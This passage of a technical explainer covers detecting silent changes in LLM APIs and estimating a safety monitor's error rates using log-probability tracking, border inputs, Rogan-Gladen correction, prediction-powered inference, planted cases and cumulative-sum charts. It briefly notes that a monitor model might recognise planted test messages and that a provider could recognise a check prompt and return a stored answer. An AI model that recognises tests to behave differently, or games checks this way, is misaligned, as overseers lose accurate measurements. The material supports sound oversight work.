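| Tuesday 3 | −0.58 | −1.21 | −2.56 |
| Tuesday 4 | −0.60 | −1.21 | −2.56 |
| Tuesday average | −0.60 | −1.20 | −2.56 |

No two requests gave identical numbers, so a test for equality would have reported a change even within Monday. The operator instead takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and then the mean of those differences:

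S = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.12

To test whether 0.12 is large, the operator assumes that nothing changed. The labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are then arbitrary, so dividing the eight requests into any other two groups of four should give a similar S. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the one with the days swapped reach 0.12, because for every token all of Monday's values lie on one side of all of Tuesday's. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which is evidence of a change at the usual 5% level.

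With three requests a day there would be 20 divisions, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10. With ten a day there are 184,756, so the software tries a random sample of them. If a token is missing from one reply's list, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest log-probability in that reply.

This procedure treats requests as interchangeable when the model has not changed. Requests sent at noon and at midnight may not be interchangeable, because the server's load affects the batch size. Using windows that each cover a whole day avoids most of this problem.

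### APIs that return only text

Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities from 710 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider), and only 164 (23%) returned them. For the others, a customer has to check for changes using the model's output text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from a reference. The reference can be a copy of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. They compare two replies to a prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the model is unchanged, an old reply should match a new one about as often as two old replies match each other. The test statistic is

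D = average match among old replies + average match among new replies − 2 × average match between old and new

If replies share 12 tokens on average within each group but only 9 across groups, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If nothing has changed, D is close to 0. Shuffling the replies between the two groups gives a p-value, as it does for log-probabilities.

This takes many tokens because each reply at T = 1 is a random draw. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead look for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. If all other tokens have negligible probability and the two logits differ by d, the leading token has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose a small update changes d from 0 to 0.02. At T = 1, the split moves from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, which would take tens of thousands of replies to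 notice. At T = 0.01, it moves to 88:12. On an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature.

Exact ties between the most likely tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding creates them, and numerical noise then determines which token is returned. The resulting variation makes a test for identical outputs unreliable, but it also helps find prompts that produce ties. The method sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that return more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Every later check sends the five prompts three times each and measures how much the distribution of answers has changed.

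The check needs several prompts because three replies from one prompt are too few to judge by. A prompt that is still tied 50:50 returns the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, which looks the same as one token having taken over. If the prompts vary independently, all five do this in the same check only once in 1,024 checks.

### Sensitivity and cost

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models of up to 8 billion parameters in 58 ways each, by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding noise. The changes ranged from very slight to severe. AUROC measures how well each test separates altered models from unaltered ones. They later tested border inputs on a larger set of nine models, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The costs are for hourly use at GPT-4.1's prices.

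| Method | Sent each hour | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 prompt, once | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 100 prompts, once | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, once | $146 | 0.670 |
| Border inputs | 5 prompts, 3 times each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra benchmark (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so log-probability tracking's only clear advantage is its lower price. That price covers one request an hour. Each test in this comparison used ten replies per prompt on each side, which would take 20 hours to collect at that rate. Sending ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year. Border inputs give a complete check every hour for $2.20, because the operator has already saved the reference.

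Model equality testing has done better in some other evaluations. Gao and colleagues designed it partly to detect quantization, which is not among the alterations in this benchmark. In their simulations, it detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, although it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. In the later comparison, its AUROC rose to 0.88 at temperature 0, at a cost of $67 a year. But when Cai and colleagues re-tested it on smaller quantized models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its probability of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the test's false-alarm rate. Operators who rely on this test should first try it on a deliberately altered model of the kind they use.

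Chauvin and colleagues found LoRA fine-tuning hard to detect with any of the methods they first compared. After 16 training steps, LoRA had changed the weights of one model over a thousand times less than full fine-tuning had.

### Suspected changes in commercial APIs

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints from 10 providers, querying them hourly over more than four months, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. At a 5% significance level, nearly 19,000 of these would have been false alarms, so repeated checks need a stricter rule than a single test. The researchers compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

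They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Of these, 34 were on models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

It is not known how many of the 37 flagged changes were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. At least one case was probably cosmetic, since the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The rule could also have missed many real changes. An S of 1.0 means log-probabilities moved by 1 on average, so a typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but a shift that small would probably not have counted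 as a change in the field.

The field test of border inputs checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. This shows that the method works on a live service, but a complete swap should be among the easier changes to detect. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and rules, so this is not evidence that providers have started changing models more often.

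In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether providers were serving the Llama models that Meta had published. They flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that Together did not learn of the research before publication.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means the replies now come from a different distribution, but not necessarily that a judge's grades or an agent's success rate have moved. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in accuracy (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart although both failed nearly every task, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. After an alarm, the operator has to re-score the reference items to measure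 the effect on a judge's scores.

Log-probability tracking cannot identify the cause either, because new weights, a new system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions) and a different type of GPU can all move the averages. A change in the serving software alone can also affect accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which one model ran under five serving programs with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by 16.6 points. Part of the variation came from default settings that a user could have corrected.

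A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that the model is the same. If it reads only the first token, it cannot detect a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and return a stored answer, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and serious damage to the provider's reputation. Practical problems have already occurred. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, which raises the cost from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. Border inputs failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the customer never sees the first token.

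### Serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes unintended changes from the provider's side. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change on August 29, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. A faulty configuration introduced on August 25 made Claude occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code.

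In late August, Anthropic also rewrote its token-selection code to fix a rounding problem. Some operations used 16-bit arithmetic and others used 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. The rewrite removed an older workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. The bug gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

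Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite a corrupted token. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where they would be routed the same way as customer requests.

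A fault that affects a small share of requests is hard to detect with any average. Suppose the monitor in the running example were a hosted model, and faulty servers flagged nothing. If 0.8% of requests were affected, daily flags would fall from 2,880 to 2,857, which is less than the variation of about 50 expected from chance alone. If 16% were affected all day, flags would fall to about 2,419, and the monitor would miss another 144 harmful messages.

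Log-probability tracking has the same weakness. At one request an hour, a day's window has an 18% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the window would typically include about four affected requests, but the other 20 would dilute their effect. The fault would have to shift the log-probabilities on the affected servers by more than 6 to push S above 1.0, which means changing the probabilities by a factor of about 500. An operator looking for partial faults would therefore do better to examine individual outlying replies as well as averages.

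Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes problems that no API check could have found, because they were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and related products, while the API had not changed. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays, accepting slightly worse results in its tests. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. A change on March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its actions.

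Neither internal use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The forgetting occurred only in sessions resumed after a break, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that engineers tested. On April 16, after several weeks of testing had shown no regression, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. Operators who depend on a product like this have to run their reference tasks through the product itself and include an hour's break in some of them.

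## Estimating a monitor's errors on live traffic from few labels

To measure a monitor's error rates on today's traffic, the operator needs people to label some of it. Labels are expensive, and if only 1% of messages are harmful, nearly all the labels in a random sample would go to harmless ones. Statisticians have developed methods that get more information from each label, and these methods rely on different assumptions about what has stayed the same.

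### Correcting the flagged share

An operator who knows both error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. Rearranging the equation for the flagged share gives

flagged share = FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR)

prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

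In the running example, longer messages have doubled the false positive rate to 0.04 and raised the flagged share to 4.86%. With the stale true positive rate of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.02, the formula estimates prevalence at 0.0286 / 0.88, or 3.25%. With the current false positive rate, it gives 0.0086 / 0.86, or the correct 1%. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate moves the estimate by about 1.1 points, which is more than the prevalence itself.

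If the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate, the corrected estimate is negative, and analysts usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged share below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. The study's intervals include this uncertainty, but they depend on the error rates being the same across all 65,704 pairs.

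Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the average too high, so an operator who averages daily estimates should keep the negative ones. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) reports this upward bias in simulated antibody surveys when prevalence was 5% or less and the false positive rate was 5% or more. At a prevalence of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in only 90–91% of simulations.

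### How precise the correction is

The error rates come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to judges and include this uncertainty. Write s for the flagged share of n messages, π for the prevalence, t and f for the true and false positive rates, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled bad and harmless cases. The variance of the estimate is then

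[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval work better with small samples, and they publish the Python code.

For the monitor as it performed before messages got longer, 500 labelled harmless cases and 100 labelled bad ones give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on a prevalence of 1%, so the interval runs from zero to about 2.4%. The harmless cases account for 99% of the variance, so labelling more bad ones would barely reduce the error. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 7,000 labelled harmless cases.

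Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels between harmless and bad cases gives about 15 harmless cases for every bad one in this example. The rule uses the flagged share in place of prevalence, and here the flagged share is nearly three times the prevalence. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 46 to 1.

They tested the intervals on a simulated judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of poor ones. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

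They also used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, but the corrected ones did so in only 46%, because the small labelled sample added noise. With 40% of the votes as labels, the correction raised that share from 61% to 75%.

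Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues derived a condition that must hold before the corrected estimate can have a lower variance than an estimate from the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and poor answers must be right more than 85% of the time to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

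The monitor in the running example does not meet it either. Labeling 1,000 random messages gives an estimate of the share of bad ones with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Using the same labels to estimate the monitor's error rates and then correct the share it flags gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. The correction is more useful when the operator has old labels and wants to apply them to new traffic.

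### Which corrections survive which shift

Old labels are useful only if something they measured has stayed the same, and Lee and colleagues compare five estimates by what that must be. The table shows these estimates for the running example, using labels from the starting point, when prevalence was 1% and the flagged share was 2.88%. The flagged share is now 4.86%.

| Estimate | What must stay the same | Prevalence it gives |
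|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | Nothing, but false alarms must equal misses | 4.86% |
| Share of old labels that were bad | Prevalence | 1.00% |
| Flagged share minus the old average gap | Gap between flagged share and prevalence | 2.98% |
| Old meaning of a flag | Share of flagged messages that are bad, and of unflagged ones | 1.62% |
| Rogan-Gladen | True and false positive rates | 3.25% |

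If misuse has surged and the error rates are unchanged, the true prevalence is 3.25%, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right. If messages have instead become longer, the true prevalence is still 1%, and only the old labelled share is right. Today's flagged share is the same in both cases, so no formula that combines it with old labels can be right in both.

An estimate that assumes a fixed share of flagged messages are bad fails in a surge, because that share depends on the prevalence of misuse. At the starting point, 900 of 2,880 flagged messages were bad, or 31%. When misuse rises to 3.25%, 2,925 of 4,860 are bad, or 60%, although the monitor works as before. Multiplying the new number of flags by 31% misses about 70% of the rise in bad flagged messages.

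Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that varied the accuracy of the labelled answers from 25% to 75% while keeping the judge's error rates and the true accuracy of the test answers fixed. Of the corrections compared, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased. The simulation tested only a change in how common correct answers are. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type can change the judge's error rates, which would bias their estimate too.

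### When the inputs change the error rates

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group, and combining the results. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of short harmless responses and 12% of long ones, and catches 90% of bad responses of either length. If long responses grow from almost none to 20% of the traffic, the overall false positive rate rises from 2% to 4%.

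The monitor now flags 2.88% of short messages and 12.78% of long ones. Correcting each share with the monitor's error rates for that length gives a prevalence of 1% in both groups, and so 1% overall. The correction works for any mix of lengths, as long as the error rates at each length stay the same. But someone must have labelled enough long messages beforehand and known that length was the condition to watch.

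A monitor's error rates can also depend on which version of the system it monitors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when evaluators estimate a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points).

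The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch in the error rates has a much larger effect when J is small. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates across models.

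Sharing labels between two models can be unsafe even when there is no clear difference in J. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Similarly, if an operator updates a chatbot and uses the old version's labels to correct the new version's scores, a small improvement could look like a decline.

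### Scoring everything and labelling a few

With fresh labels on a random sample of current traffic, the operator no longer has to assume that old error rates still hold. Prediction-powered inference runs the monitor on all messages, has people label a few, and corrects the overall flagged share by the average gap on the labelled ones:

prevalence = flagged share of all messages + average of (label − flag) over the labelled messages

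The label is 1 for a bad message and 0 for a harmless one, and the monitor's flag is coded the same way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. A poor monitor makes the interval wider, but the interval remains valid as long as the labelled messages are representative of the traffic.

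Suppose the monitor flags 4.86% of a day's traffic, and reviewers label 1,000 random messages from that day. The monitor flagged 49 of these messages, but the reviewers find that 10 are bad. The average gap between the labels and the flags is (10 − 49) / 1,000, or −3.9 percentage points. Adding this gap to the overall flag rate gives an estimate that 4.86 − 3.90 = 0.96% of traffic is bad, and nobody needs to know that the monitor's false positive rate had doubled to calculate it.

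However, the 1,000 labels alone would have given 1.00% with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The prediction-powered estimate has a standard error of about 0.6, because the many false alarms make the gap vary. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the flags by a number λ:

prevalence = share of labels that are bad + λ × (flagged share of all messages − flagged share of labelled messages)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the monitor. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that minimises the variance. Here that λ is about 0.18, and it reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.31 points with the labels alone to 0.29.

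The method saves far more labels when the event is common and the judge is accurate. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and we use the judge that passes 95% of good answers and 10% of poor ones. With 200 labels alone, the estimated share of good answers has a standard error of 3.2 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on a very large number of other answers reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Achieving that with labels alone would take about 650 labels.

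Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples, whereas Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when prevalence changes. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic being measured, so there is no shift between the two, while Lee and colleagues consider labels collected earlier and reused. An operator with fresh random labels should use PPI++, and one with only old labels can use Rogan-Gladen if there is good reason to think that only the prevalence has changed.

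### The cost of finding misses

An operator cannot work out from prevalence alone how many bad messages the monitor misses. On the day with longer messages, the monitor flags 4,860 of 100,000 messages, and 900 of the flagged messages are bad. It misses another 100 bad messages among the 95,140 it does not flag.

Labelling 300 flagged messages finds about 56 bad ones, which gives an estimate of 900 bad flagged messages in total, give or take about 210. Labelling 1,000 unflagged messages finds about one bad one. If it finds exactly one, the 95% interval for the number of bad messages the monitor missed runs from 2 to about 530. The true positive rate could then be anywhere from 63% to nearly 100%, even if the 900 is exact.

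About 35% of such samples contain no misses. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a study of document retrieval, points out that the estimated true positive rate is then exactly 1. The data are still compatible with a much lower rate. If n labels include no misses, the true share of misses could be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 labels, that upper limit is 0.3%, or 285 misses, which would make the true positive rate 76%.

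Finding 30 misses takes about 28,500 labels. At one minute per message, that is 475 hours of reading. An operator could spread the work over a month at 1,000 labels a day, but would learn only the average for the month and might not notice if the monitor failed in the last week.

Labelling the two groups separately at least lets the operator choose how much effort to spend on each. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this design to count police crash reports that mention a pregnancy. It examines every report flagged by a text search, checks a random one-in-ten sample of the rest with a single question, and adds the two results. In the running example, a one-in-ten sample would mean labelling 9,514 unflagged messages to find about 10 misses.

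An operator cannot avoid reviewing unflagged messages by correcting the flagged share. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people review conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality check passed all 100, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If a monitor never flags anything, its true and false positive rates are both zero, so the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes 0/0 and the flagged share contains no information about prevalence.

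The zero occurred because the software ignored a language-model judge's quality scores when deciding whether a conversation passed. A conversation could fail only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in the current set, so reading its raw notes as well as the final flags would have revealed the fault with no human labels.

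### Sampling by the monitor's score

Most misses probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by reading more messages from that range. This is stratified sampling. The operator divides the unflagged messages into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and adds up the estimates:

misses = sum over bands of (messages in the band × share of labelled messages that are bad)

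Suppose 5,140 unflagged messages score close to the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses, while the other 90,000 contain 20. If reviewers label 500 messages from each group, they find about eight misses among those near the threshold and usually none among the rest. The standard error of the estimated total number of misses is 66, compared with 97 if they label 1,000 unflagged messages chosen at random. Random sampling would need about 2,200 labels for the same precision.

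*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for measuring how much prohibited content platforms miss. It notes that a poor classifier makes the score bands less useful but cannot bias the estimate, because people supply the labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimated true positive rate was 0.014 with samples from ten bands and 0.034 with random samples.

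Misses that the monitor scores as clearly harmless limit the gain. In the example, the lower band contains only a fifth of the misses but contributes most of the uncertainty, because each miss found there represents 180 messages. Even the best division of the 1,000 labels, which puts about two thirds of them in the lower band, only reduces the standard error from 66 to 63.

Labels from the lower band can also reveal a new kind of misuse. If 1,000 requests of this kind arrive each day in a form that the monitor scores like ordinary text, more than 900 of them fall in the lower band. An operator who labels 500 messages from that band would then find about five cases of misuse, where they would normally find none. An operator who reads only borderline messages would miss most of these requests.

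### Daily audits at Pinterest

Pinterest samples its traffic in this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run for more than a year across several policy areas. It estimates the share of views that went to content violating a policy. Instead of using bands, it gives each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and with the risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The estimate then reverses this preference:

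prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance) / sum of (views / chance)

The sums run over the sampled items, and the label is 1 for a violation. An item with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection therefore counts 100 times as much per view as one with a 1-in-10 chance. Because the system records each item's chance, a change in the risk model should make the estimate noisier but not bias it. When Pinterest updates that model, it calculates one estimate with the old scores and one with the new, then checks that the two estimates agree.

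A language model does most of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that the system processes more than a million items a day, about 100 times what human reviewers handled, at about 95% less cost per label. Labels arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks. People label a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest also retests the model on fresh sets of expert-labelled items. On such sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

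Pinterest does not publish its prevalence figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much labelling errors affect them. The effect can be large when violations are rare. If 1% of views are violations, and a labelling model catches 90% of them but wrongly labels 1% of harmless views as violations, the measured prevalence is 1.89%, even though the model is right 98.9% of the time. Sampling more items would not remove this bias. The paper describes the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option, but Pinterest prefers to keep the main figure simple and track the labelling model's error rates separately.

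The problem gets worse for rarer events. OpenAI used at least about 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often models misbehave in live use. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear 20 times in such a sample, and a judge with a false positive rate of 0.01% would add about 20 false positives. People therefore need to check the positive labels before reporting such a rate.

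### Planted cases

Operators can also measure misses by inserting messages they know to be bad. If the monitor flags 270 of 300 planted messages, its true positive rate on them is 90%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Nobody has to search through harmless traffic to get this estimate. Planted messages pass through the same servers, thresholds and review queues as real ones, so they can reveal a fault such as a disconnected alarm. Operators have to remove them from the counts afterwards.

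The 90% applies only to messages like the planted ones. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI systems with generated cases, notes that types of situation missing from those cases cannot affect the measured rate. Generating more conversations reduces the statistical uncertainty, but applying the result to live traffic still requires a separate argument.

In the running example, when 1,000 new requests a day arrive in wording that the monitor does not recognise, its true positive rate on real traffic falls to 46%. Planted messages in the old wording would still give an estimate of 90%. Planted messages can also differ from real misuse in length, language or surrounding conversation, and a language model acting as the monitor might recognise them as tests.

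Using real messages as planted cases helps with style but introduces another bias. Most bad messages an operator has on file are there because the monitor flagged them, so planting copies mainly tests whether the monitor can catch the same messages again. Misses that reviewers find by reading random unflagged messages do not have this bias, but in the running example reviewers find about one per thousand labels.

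## Deciding when a change is large enough to raise an alarm

Fresh labels give an operator a new estimate of the monitor's error rates every day, and these estimates vary by chance even when the monitor's performance hasn't changed. The operator therefore needs a rule for when to act. An operator who tests daily for a change in an error rate, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, will eventually get a false alarm, because the 5% threshold limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single test.

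### The problem with testing every day

If each day's test uses only that day's labels and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 79% over a 30-day month. The first false alarm arrives after 20 days on average. The chance of a false alarm grows in the same way over the steps of an agent's task.

Testing all the data collected so far makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. For an ordinary 5% test of an average, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 looks and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a standard lower limit that should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The limit met that error rate when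 they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of simulations with at least one error soon passed 10%.

An operator could divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving test number i a share proportional to 1/i². The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. But the test on day 30 has to use a significance level of about 0.003%, so only a very large change would raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such corrections too strict, because they don't account for the overlap between the data in successive tests.

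### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up small deviations over time instead of judging each reading alone:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − T − k)

Here xₜ is today's reading, T is its normal value and k is an allowance, usually half the shift worth detecting. The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. The allowance makes C tend to fall back to zero while nothing is wrong. The maximum keeps C from going negative during a run of good days, because a negative C could hide a later problem.

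In the running example, suppose reviewers label 50 randomly chosen harmless messages a day. The monitor's normal false positive rate is 2%, so it wrongly flags one of them a day on average, or two if the rate doubles. The operator therefore sets T to 1 and k to 0.5. If the monitor wrongly flags 2, 1, 3, 2 and 4 messages on five successive days, C is 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2 and 4.5 at the end of those days.

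The documentation for the statistics software SAS describes how to choose h and k from average run lengths, the average number of readings before an alarm. The run should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. Standard tables list these lengths for readings that follow a bell curve. The daily count in the example has a standard deviation of about 1, so according to the tables, a threshold of 5 gives one false alarm about every 930 days.

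The real figure is only about 310 days, because counts of rare events are skewed and days with four or more false flags are about three times as common as a bell curve predicts. Raising the threshold to 6.5 brings the average back to about 1,000 days. The chart then takes about 12 days to detect a doubled false positive rate.

A wrong baseline is even more harmful. If the true rate at the start was 2.5% rather than 2%, the chart with a threshold of 6.5 gives a false alarm about every 140 days. A baseline of 1,000 harmless messages has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so it could easily be off by half a point. The operator needs a long stretch of readings known to be free of drift. They can then repeatedly draw random days from the record, run the chart on them, and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

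According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), if the operator knows the exact distributions of the readings before and after the change, a cumulative-sum chart built from them has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length. The paper adds that even a valid threshold can be hard to find without a stable, known distribution or a good sample of earlier readings.

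### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process gives a guarantee about false alarms without requiring a threshold set by simulation. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the monitor's false positive rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Each labelled harmless message multiplies the gambler's wealth by the probability of the monitor's result at a 4% rate divided by its probability at a 2% rate. A false flag multiplies wealth by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a correct pass multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

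If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

so the gambler cannot expect to make money. If the rate is below 2%, the gambler loses on average. If it has risen to 4%, typical wealth grows by about 0.8% per message:

| Labelled harmless messages | Typical wealth at a rate of 2% | Typical wealth at a rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
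| 200 | 0.28 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 23.9 |

At a 4% false-flag rate, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 380 messages, about 15 of them false flags instead of the normal seven or eight. The message count varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 340.

The operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of this ever happening if nothing has changed is at most α. To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with 1 unit and stop on reaching 20. The game is fair at best, so their average final wealth cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, they alone would push the average above 1. The limit holds even if the operator checks after every message.

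The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes each bet before seeing the label and the chance of a false flag is at most 2% for every message, given what happened to the earlier ones. Messages from the same conversation can break the second condition, so reviewers should label only one per conversation.

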